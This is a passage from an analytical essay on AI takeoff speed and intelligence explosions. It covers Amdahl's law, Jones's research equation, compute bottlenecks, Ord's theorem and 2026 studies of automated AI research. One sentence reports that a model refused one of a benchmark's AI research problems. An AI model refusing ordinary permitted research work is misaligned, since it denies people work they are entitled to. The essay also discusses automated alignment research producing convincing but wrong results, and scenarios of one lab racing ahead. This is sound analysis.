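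If AI 2027 is right about what happens in the lab, the company's staff will have the best evidence, because they can see how much faster research is going. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, outsiders can learn more by watching how long hospitals, offices and factories take to change how they work.

AI 2027 may be right about basic research, and Narayanan and Kapoor about applications, so the accounts conflict less than they seem to. The main disagreement is over whether a lab can reach superintelligence using only benchmarks and computer experiments. If a lab has to learn from how its systems perform in ordinary use, the slower pace of applications will hold back basic research.

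### Several routes and several steps

Genewein and colleagues start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system about as capable as a median person at most cognitive tasks. Their standard for superintelligence is that it should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

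The report describes four routes from one to the other: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating agents, and recursive improvement. The routes can run in parallel, and progress on one may help the others. In discussing groups of agents, the report cites Drexler for the idea that they could emerge from a market in AI services. It treats recursive improvement separately.

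Drexler's argument combines AI services with AI self-improvement by making AI research one of the services. It helps to separate the two because a million AI workers might outperform any human organisation without ever improving their own design, and a small team might keep improving a single model without any market in services.

Genewein and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in groups of AI agents, in which specialists work more efficiently, this frees resources for more agents, and the bigger group allows further specialisation. They add that today's groups gain mostly from working in parallel. The "specialists" are often copies of one general model with different instructions, so there is little evidence yet for the deep division of labour that Drexler had in mind.

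The report also questions the idea that change would come in a single step when AI reaches human level. It says nobody can rule out that AI will keep accelerating beyond that point, in which case a series of transformative changes across science and technology may be a better picture. Falling costs could produce such a series even without new abilities. On the report's conservative estimate, the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. Uses would become affordable at different times in different fields.

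A series of changes fits the services model well, since services for chip design, medicine and law would probably mature at different times. These changes could still come quickly, and the report leaves open whether recursive improvement would explode or taper off.

Drexler's model fits many of these forecasts because it concerns how progress is organised. Suppose a hundred AI services together do nearly all of AI research. If one company owns them all and keeps them to itself, the result could resemble the scenario in AI 2027. If many companies sell them and customers put them to work quickly, output might grow as Christiano describes. If customers take twenty years to adopt what the research produces, daily life might change at the pace that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The model fits badly only with Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a single system rewrites itself and leaves everyone else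 behind.

| Model | Speed | Smoothness | Developers | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Probably minutes to years | Depends on effort and difficulty | Formula leaves it open | AI does more of the work and gains do not get much harder |
| Yudkowsky | Possibly a week, at most a few years | Sudden | One | Few in public |
| Hanson | A decade's transition, then doublings within months | Many small steps | Many | Visible problems, faster growth |
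| Christiano | Output doubles in four years, later in one | Continuous | Many | Growth near 19 percent a year |
| AI 2027 | Fast | Sudden to outsiders | One lab, or a few | Faster research inside the lab |
| AI as Normal Technology | Decades | Gradual | Many | Slow adoption, sector by sector |
| Drexler | Open | Probably continuous | Open | People do a shrinking share of research tasks |

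## How the share of automated research tasks sets the speed of research

As AI takes over research tasks, research speeds up only slightly while people still do much of the work, then sharply once they do very little.

### Amdahl's law

The reason comes from computer design. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time, so the other parts limit the overall speedup.

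Research has the same limit. Say that a project takes people 100 days, and that AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it s times as fast. People still need 100 × (1 − f) days for their part, and AI needs 100 × f/s days for the rest. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI does half the work of a 100-day research project 20 times as fast, the project takes 52.5 days. Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would still take 50 days.

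| Share of work automated | Speed-up if AI is 20 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |
| 100% | 20 | No limit |

Making AI faster speeds up research more as the share of automated tasks rises from the top of the table to the bottom. A developer that has automated half of its research gains almost nothing by making those tasks faster still, and would gain more by automating other tasks. At 99 percent, it would gain more by making AI faster, because the automated tasks now take up most of the remaining time.

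Even if automation proceeds at a steady rate, research therefore speeds up by more each year. If AI that works instantly takes over another ten percentage points of the work each year, research goes twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight, and ten times as fast after nine. The tasks in this example are all alike, and automating the last ones makes a bigger difference only because so little other work remains.

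The fraction f refers to the time people used to spend, and is easy to confuse with other measures, such as the share of code that AI writes. AI can write most of a company's code while people still steer or contribute to most changes. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that people did so for about 88 percent of its code changes.

### A toy model of the shrinking human share

The law gives the speed of research for any given share of automated tasks, but not how that share changes over time. A toy model illustrates how much that change matters. Let h be the share of the work that humans still do, and assume AI does the rest instantly, so research runs at 1/h times its original speed. In both versions below, h falls from 1 to one half in the first year.

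In the first version, the human share h halves every year, regardless of the speed of research. The speed therefore doubles every year and is about a thousand times the original after ten years. This is ordinary exponential growth, and h never reaches zero.

In the second version, automation is itself a product of research, so it advances in proportion to research speed. The percentage rate at which h shrinks is then proportional to 1/h:

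(dh/dt) / h = −k × (1/h), which simplifies to dh/dt = −k.

The human share now falls in a straight line, reaching half after one year and zero after two. Research runs twice as fast after 12 months, four times as fast after 18 and eight times as fast after 21. It passes a thousand times the original speed with less than a day to go. The last stretch is unrealistic, because real AI takes time to work and experiments take time to run. Someone who tracked only the human share would see it drop by about four percentage points every month, with no sign that research was speeding up.

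Drexler's phrase "asymptotically recursive" covers both versions, because the human share halves repeatedly in each. The halvings continue forever in one version but all finish within two years in the other.

The versions differ in how much research each halving takes. In the second, every halving takes the same amount. In the first, each takes twice as much as the one before, which exactly cancels the doubled speed. If each took three times as much, the halvings would come further and further apart, and research would still get faster but at a falling percentage rate. Developers probably automate the easier tasks first, which is some reason to expect the amount to rise, but it is hard to guess from first principles whether it more than doubles each time.

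### Moving people to the remaining tasks

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks in fixed proportions. New tasks that automation creates, which came up as an objection to Drexler's syllogism, would add to the human share and lower the speed-up. Replacing some human work with extra automated work would raise it. For example, a team whose coding takes almost no time might test fifty versions of an idea instead of spending a week deciding which one to test.

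When applied to a whole organisation, the law also assumes that people whose tasks are automated can move to the work that remains. Suppose a laboratory has 50 people who write code and 50 who design and interpret experiments, and AI takes over all the coding. If the coders cannot do anything else, each project finishes sooner because nobody waits for code, but the laboratory still completes only as many experiments as before. If the coders can move to designing and interpreting experiments, and do it equally well, output doubles, which is the law's figure. The real gain is likely to be smaller when the remaining work takes rare skills.

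### Weak links

Economists have studied the same limit for whole economies. They call tasks complements when plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed automation in an economy with complementary tasks and gave conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count that work among the founding contributions to the economics of self-improving AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

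The main obstacle is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. When machines make some goods very cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on the rest, so the slow sectors increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows. This is why Aghion and his co-authors emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth. In a 2026 working paper, *Past automation and future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that the growth explosion is restrained by "weak links", slow tasks that hold back everything produced with their help.

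This is a good argument about economies, but it applies to AI research only if AI research has weak links of its own. Many of the economy's likely weak links, such as nursing and building, play no part in designing a training method. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI research could instead be held back by a shortage of compute for experiments, or by human labour if AI agents can help with some parts of research but lack "taste", the judgement of what is worth trying. They add that a feedback loop may weaken as a bottleneck starts to limit progress, so AI research could speed itself up for a while and then slow down.

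### Cheaper AI labour and a smaller human share

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adapts the model of Aghion and his co-authors to AI research and divides research into complementary tasks. Older models treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Taken literally, these models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

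The model holds the number of human researchers fixed, along with the stock of chips that run AI researchers. AI can then improve in two ways. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks. If A stands for the level of AI technology, then

human-only share of tasks = A^(−μ) and efficiency = c × A^η,

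where c is a constant, μ measures how quickly better technology shrinks the human-only share and η how quickly it makes AI labour cheaper. Doing an automated task better counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli assumes that within a single task quality and quantity are interchangeable.

Suppose AI labour were unlimited. Research could then go faster than people alone could manage by at most a factor of

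1 / (human-only share)^(1/(1−σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, or how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With σ at zero this is Amdahl's law for instant AI. With Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times at 50 percent automation, where Amdahl's law gives 2, and about 370 times at 90 percent, where it gives 10. These large numbers deserve little trust. The value 0.61 comes from a model of automation across the economy, and Tadepalli's own range runs from 0 to 0.83.

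Still, the difference shows how much depends on whether a surplus of automated work can partly replace human work. A laboratory needs someone who can pick the best idea much more when each test takes a month and a large part of the company's chips than when it can test every idea on its list.

The total supply of researchers, human and artificial, sets a second limit on the speed-up. For a company with 100 researchers and enough chips to run AI equivalent to another 1,900, Tadepalli's equations, with σ at 0.61, give a speed-up of about 4.7 times when AI can do half the tasks and 19 times when it can do 90 percent. The speed-up reaches 20 times at 95 percent and stays there however many more tasks AI learns, because the same chips have to cover all of them. Doubling the AI's efficiency would raise the speed-up only from 4.7 to 5.1 times at 50 percent automation, but from 19 to 34 times at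 90 percent.

Progress of either kind on its own therefore runs out. Very cheap AI labour cannot get past the tasks that only people can do, and a very versatile AI that never gets cheaper is a workforce of fixed size. Meanwhile new ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli shows that a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating with people and chips fixed, requires two ratios to be greater than one:

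efficiency returns = λη / β and capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β).

Here β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and λ is below one when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability returns are the number of times the human-bottleneck ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

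Tadepalli estimates both from past trends. The efficiency of AI has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies has grown slightly more slowly, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. The capability estimate is indirect, because nobody outside the companies has a list of which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days.

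Given the spread of task lengths in METR's test set, each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60 percent of the work still left to people. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. The capability returns come out at 3.45. On these figures, each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5. In the toy model above, growth is faster than exponential when this factor exceeds two.

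Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 percent ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both ratios exceeded one in 49 percent of 200,000 simulated combinations of the inputs, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of a software explosion. Efficiency was the lower ratio in 80 percent of the simulations, which is a more robust result. If that is right, the price of AI labour is more likely than the tasks AI cannot do to prevent a software explosion.

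The capability estimate is the weaker of the two, though, because it assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Some short tasks may be hard to automate for reasons other than length, and a longer horizon would not help with those.

### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

AI already does very well at research when a program can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten known faults in small language models, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and leaking private information. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It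 could see the other agents' results before trying again. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement held on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety worked on seven of the faults. Each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for one fault. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

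The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers got one attempt and could not revise it, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so is partly due to luck. But being able to repeat attempts easily is a real advantage, and a company would use it. Agents that started from a human idea also did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which is harder to explain away. People's suggestions seem to have stopped helping on problems of this kind.

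People still had to choose the faults and supply the tests. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a short post by frmsaul (2026) on the forum LessWrong, divides the work in the same way. AI can take over "number-go-up tasks", which have a score to raise, while people decide which scores are worth raising and try to understand surprising results. By Amdahl's law, the work left to people limits the overall speedup. If a team used to spend four weeks building a good test and another four finding a method that did well on it, cutting the second part to six hours doesn't quite double the team's speed.

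Models have been much worse at judging research in advance, with no score to consult. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. An AI system had written the proposals, and experienced researchers had rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Most models were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

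Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models that scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 did better, scoring 69 percent on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so TASTE provides little evidence about which models are better. It also measures agreement with researchers, whose agreement with one another was only 53 percent before discussion, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see whether the researchers were right. Even so, the benchmark used fairly clear cases, and models that can do hours of programming on their own could barely tell the better proposal from the worse. Reading two proposals takes far less time than carrying either out, so this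 result is some evidence against assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon.

The weakness does not extend to all research judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the ability to design experiments separately from the ability to code them. The model being tested only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the benchmark's eight AI research problems. On the other seven, Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best human expert needed on average 2.3 times as much computing time as the model to reach a given result, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37. They found that this advantage had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores, regardless of computing time, improved much more slowly and showed no similar acceleration.

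These problems came with a goal, a score and quick feedback, so they resemble the tasks in Chen and colleagues' study more than those in TASTE. AI seems able to choose the next experiment well when it has just seen the last one's result.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) fits this reading. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models took up the same topics and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete plans. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human papers on chance of success. Proposals unlike any human paper did worst, so the models had probably not found good ideas that researchers had missed. Here, too, the models had to commit to a plan before seeing any results.

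Broader tests have had similar results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early results on the InnovationEval benchmark that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

A company might also hand over such tasks before AI can do them well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that this is a particular danger in AI safety research, where much of the work has no clear measure of success and is hard for people to check. Automated researchers could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. The human share of the work would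 seem to have fallen, but the company would be confident in a wrong conclusion. Having people check everything would catch some of these errors, but checking is also human work, so Amdahl's law applies to it. If checking takes a tenth of the time that the research used to take, the research can go at most ten times as fast.

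## Diminishing returns and the supply of computing power

Even if AI could do every research task, progress might not accelerate. Each software improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so a growing workforce of AI researchers might only keep pace with the increasing difficulty. Those researchers would also need chips, both to run on and to test their ideas.

### Jones's research equation

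Most recent models of this problem start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

growth of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

In models of AI research, A is the efficiency of AI software, and the left-hand side is how much A rises in a given time. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is each researcher's productivity.

As in Tadepalli's model, λ (at most 1) accounts for duplicated effort, and β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. If β is 0.5 and efficiency rises fourfold, the same researchers then improve it at half the earlier percentage rate. For example, AI developers have already removed duplicated text from training data, an easy gain they cannot repeat.

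With a constant number of researchers, percentage growth therefore keeps falling. In Jones's account, technology kept growing steadily because the population of researchers grew too. AI could provide that growth by itself. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. By Ord's formula for AI labour, L is then C × A, and the equation becomes

growth of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and slows it by a factor of 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

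Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would fit into about 90 months, so the curve has a vertical asymptote there. Ord argues that a real process could approach such an asymptote only if each round of improvement were shorter than the last. If β is 0.7, each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last, and progress gradually slows.

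A developer would need very good measurements to tell these two cases apart early on. After one year, efficiency has risen 4.2-fold in the accelerating case and 3.8-fold in the slowing one. After five years, the gains are about 65,000-fold and 220-fold, though even a 220-fold gain on the same chips would be a great deal of progress.

The literature uses the letter r for two quantities. Ord's r is the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is 1.1 in the accelerating case and 0.9 in the slowing one. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, two researchers who study AI takeoff, define r as λ/β, which is 1.2 and 0.86 in the same two cases. Both versions exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values are not otherwise interchangeable. Eth and Davidson's version is the returns ratio, which, like Tadepalli's efficiency returns, measures doublings per doubling of cumulative research effort, in this case doublings of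 software efficiency.

Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since the AI researchers get cheaper but not smarter. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself smarter. But the equation could be too optimistic, because it assumes that research needs only labour.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

Researchers estimate the ratio by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, collects estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated the ratio for language models.

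| Field | Returns ratio | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Forethought |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | Forethought |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | Forethought |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | Forethought |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | Forethought |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Forethought |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.9 (1.1 to 3.2) | Tadepalli |
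| AI software, mainly the cost of running it | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | Tadepalli |

Some of these estimates are rough, including the one for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm became 28 percent more efficient a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4, an estimate that Eth and Davidson advise readers to treat with particular caution.

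They give more weight to computer vision and adjust that estimate upwards. Better ways of using a finished model multiply the gains from better training, which might as much as double the ratio. New abilities, which efficiency figures mostly don't capture, might double it again. Their best guess is then 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because past progress happened while computing power was growing, and a software explosion would happen without that growth. These adjustments are reasonable guesses, but they are as large as the differences between most of the fields, and the threshold of 1 falls in the middle of the final range.

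A more basic weakness of the historical figures is that they count researchers but not computing power. Suppose a field gets twice as many researchers and ten times as much computing power, and efficiency doubles twice. Counting only the researchers gives a ratio of two efficiency doublings per doubling of researchers, even if the extra chips made half of the discoveries possible. The computer vision estimate also measures the cost of training a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a model once it is trained.

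Better data on efficiency progress would do the most to reduce uncertainty about whether a software explosion occurs. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of that uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli draws on estimates ranging from about 9 percent a year, for improvements that help models of any size, to 3.2-fold a year, for reductions in the computing power needed to reach a given score on a graduate-level science test.

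### How fast and how far

Forethought estimates that software efficiency has recently doubled roughly every six months and guesses that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month and the returns ratio were 0.7, each later doubling would take 35 percent longer than the one before. Software would still improve about 30-fold in under a year, which Eth and Davidson compare to today's yearly progress from software and hardware together. If the ratio were 3 instead, each doubling would take 63 percent as long as the one before, and the fifth would take less than five days.

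Davidson and Thomas Houlden later simulated such explosions in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They put the returns ratio at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes a month and no effort is duplicated, a ratio of 0.4 leads to an eightfold gain in the first year, a ratio of 1.2 leads to a vertical asymptote after about nine months, and a ratio of 3.6 leads to one after about two and a half months.

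Software can improve only so far on a given stock of chips, and the size of an explosion depends on where that limit lies. The returns ratio must fall to zero at the limit, and progress would start to slow as soon as the ratio dropped below 1. Forethought argues that the limit is probably well above the first AI able to automate research, because humans are merely the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, and because developers will probably train such an AI with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood. These reasons suggest plenty of room for improvement but don't show how much.

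Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* based its estimates of how far an explosion would go on interviews about how efficiency might improve beyond the level of the brain, and how large each gain might be. In a discussion of the paper, one of the two called these estimates especially speculative. He accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. The estimates of how far an explosion would go are therefore even less reliable than the estimates of whether one would start.

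### Computing power for experiments

A company with a million AI researchers but no spare chips could not test the many ideas they produced. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, account for this by replacing labour in Jones's equation with a combination of labour and research compute. If AI can do all the work of human researchers and the supply of chips is fixed, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and research compute.

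If the elasticity is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, and progress still accelerates whenever λ exceeds β. If it is exactly 1, scarce compute reduces the benefit of extra labour, and the condition becomes (1 − γ) × λ > β, where γ is the weight of compute in research. In the accelerating case above, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, a weight of one sixth is enough to stop the acceleration.

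If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1 and compute is fixed, adding AI researchers can raise research effort only up to a limit. For example, if labour and compute start out equally important and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited labour can only double research effort. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

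The elasticity was estimated from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. The estimate is based on how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

Measuring research compute directly gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. A second model assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so the compute needed for each experiment grows over time. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10. The elasticity cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

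The results differ because the price of compute and the price of a large experiment moved in opposite directions. If a unit of compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment of near-frontier size costs ten times as much. Over the decade the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If the relevant input is raw compute, which became cheaper, that is what one would expect of a substitute. If it is large experiments, which became more expensive, the growing share suggests that the companies could not do without them.

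Neither estimate deserves much confidence. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The model with large experiments, however, relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10 percent.

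Using the wrong value for the ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant. If it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong. The result for large experiments could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio implies that each company could always run the same number of them. The high estimate is also sensitive to the data and method. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold, while the original estimate is above it.

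### Whether small experiments are enough

Forethought gives several reasons why a shortage of chips might not stop a software explosion. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, for example, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose the most informative tests and stop each one as soon as the answer is clear. Some work, such as finding better ways to prompt a finished model, needs little compute.

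More efficient software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips if the experiments stay the same size, but not if they have to keep up with the best models, because the efficiency gain also improves the full training run. A company whose chips can handle ten near-frontier tests a month can still run only ten after its software becomes twice as efficient, although the models in those tests will be better.

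The company could get around this by learning more from small models. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, the company could run a thousand times as many tests. This is partly possible already, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But if the ability to extrapolate from small models stays constant, it raises the number of useful tests only once. To keep a software explosion going when large experiments are essential, AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from smaller ones.

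There is some evidence that small experiments miss much of the benefit an innovation would bring in a large model, and so may make a useful innovation look useless. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without certain innovations to see where past efficiency gains came from. Tadepalli reports that the researchers accounted for a gain of about 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold did not depend on the model's scale.

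Cunningham and colleagues take this as conclusive evidence against the usual way of measuring software progress, which treats better algorithms and more compute as interchangeable. They also suggest a less discouraging explanation, that developers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to build ever larger ones. If their supply of chips were fixed, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. If this is right, past progress is a poor guide to what AI researchers could find with a fixed supply.

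A company could test much of this directly by randomly giving some research teams twice as many people, others twice as much compute, others both, and the rest neither. If labour and compute are close complements, doubling the people alone should add almost nothing to progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this experiment would be expensive and that varying the amount of AI labour instead would cost less. Asking research managers how much more progress they would expect in each case would be cheaper still. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials.

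However, a trial at one scale would not fully decide between their two models, because the two differ on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. The company would have to repeat the trial with AI models of several sizes and check whether the ideas that do best in small tests also do best in large ones.

### Other possible bottlenecks

Experiments are one of five inputs that Cunningham and colleagues think could hold back the loop.

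| Input in short supply | How it could slow progress |
|---|---|
| Human labour | People still have to do some tasks, such as judging which ideas are worth trying |
| Compute for experiments | Researchers have more ideas than they can test |
| Compute for running AI researchers | Better AI helps less if the company can run only a few copies |
| Data | Models run out of good material to learn from |
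| Compute for training | New methods work only in larger training runs than the company can afford |

Three of these inputs use the same chips, so easing one shortage can make another worse. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Whether data will run short is disputed. One view is that most software progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would ease a shortage. Another is that most of this progress consists of better data, such as filtered web text and new training exercises. AI might be able to produce more of these exercises, but filtering web text seems to be a gain developers can make only once.

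Progress can also come in spurts if AI is good at improving only some parts of the software. Amdahl's law applies here too. If two steps in training a model use the same amount of computing power and AI can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient. Other parts can improve only so far. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

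In a test by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human programmers compete. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but roughly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human labour diminished much more slowly. This was a single task, but the result suggests that running AI researchers for longer is a poor substitute for having better ones.

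Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the whole loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They put the returns ratio at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. At that ratio, doubling efficiency must also double research effort to keep up the pace, which means about 15 percent more research for each point on the index.

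The best Claude models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which would be a gain of 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is probably an overestimate. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

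Like Tadepalli's, this conclusion depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That rate would raise the returns ratio to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough. If AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, the gain is about 4 percent per point, which is below the threshold on either estimate.

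## How long each round of improvement takes

Before a better AI system can help build its successor, someone has to design, train and test it. Models based on Jones's equation leave out this delay and treat improvement as continuous, so a returns ratio above 1 leads to a vertical asymptote. Ord adds the delay and finds that an asymptote is much harder to reach.

Ord compares the loop to a microphone near a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the feedback howl gets louder in steps of that length. Steps that short rarely matter, but a step in AI development can last months.

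### Ord's theorem

The time it takes to go once around a loop is its generation time, a term that Ord borrows from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Let Aₙ be the AI's ability after n rounds and Tₙ the length of the nth round. Ability reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if

- the generation times add up to a finite total: Σ Tₙ < ∞, and
- the gains add up without bound: Σ (Aₙ − Aₙ₋₁) = ∞.

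If the rounds take infinite time in total, only finitely many can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite on that date. If the total gain is bounded, ability stays bounded however many rounds there are. If the total time is finite and the total gain is unbounded, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and ability passes every finite level by then.

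Progress can reach an asymptote only if the total length of all the rounds is finite, and rounds can keep getting shorter without meeting that condition. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit. Four of them take more than two years, 11 take more than three and 31 take more than four. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, starting from 1 year, the total never exceeds two years, and a gain of one point per round is enough to produce an asymptote. If rounds have a minimum length, no gain per round is large enough to produce one.

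Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which also depends on how much each round achieves:

doubling time = generation time / number of doublings in the round.

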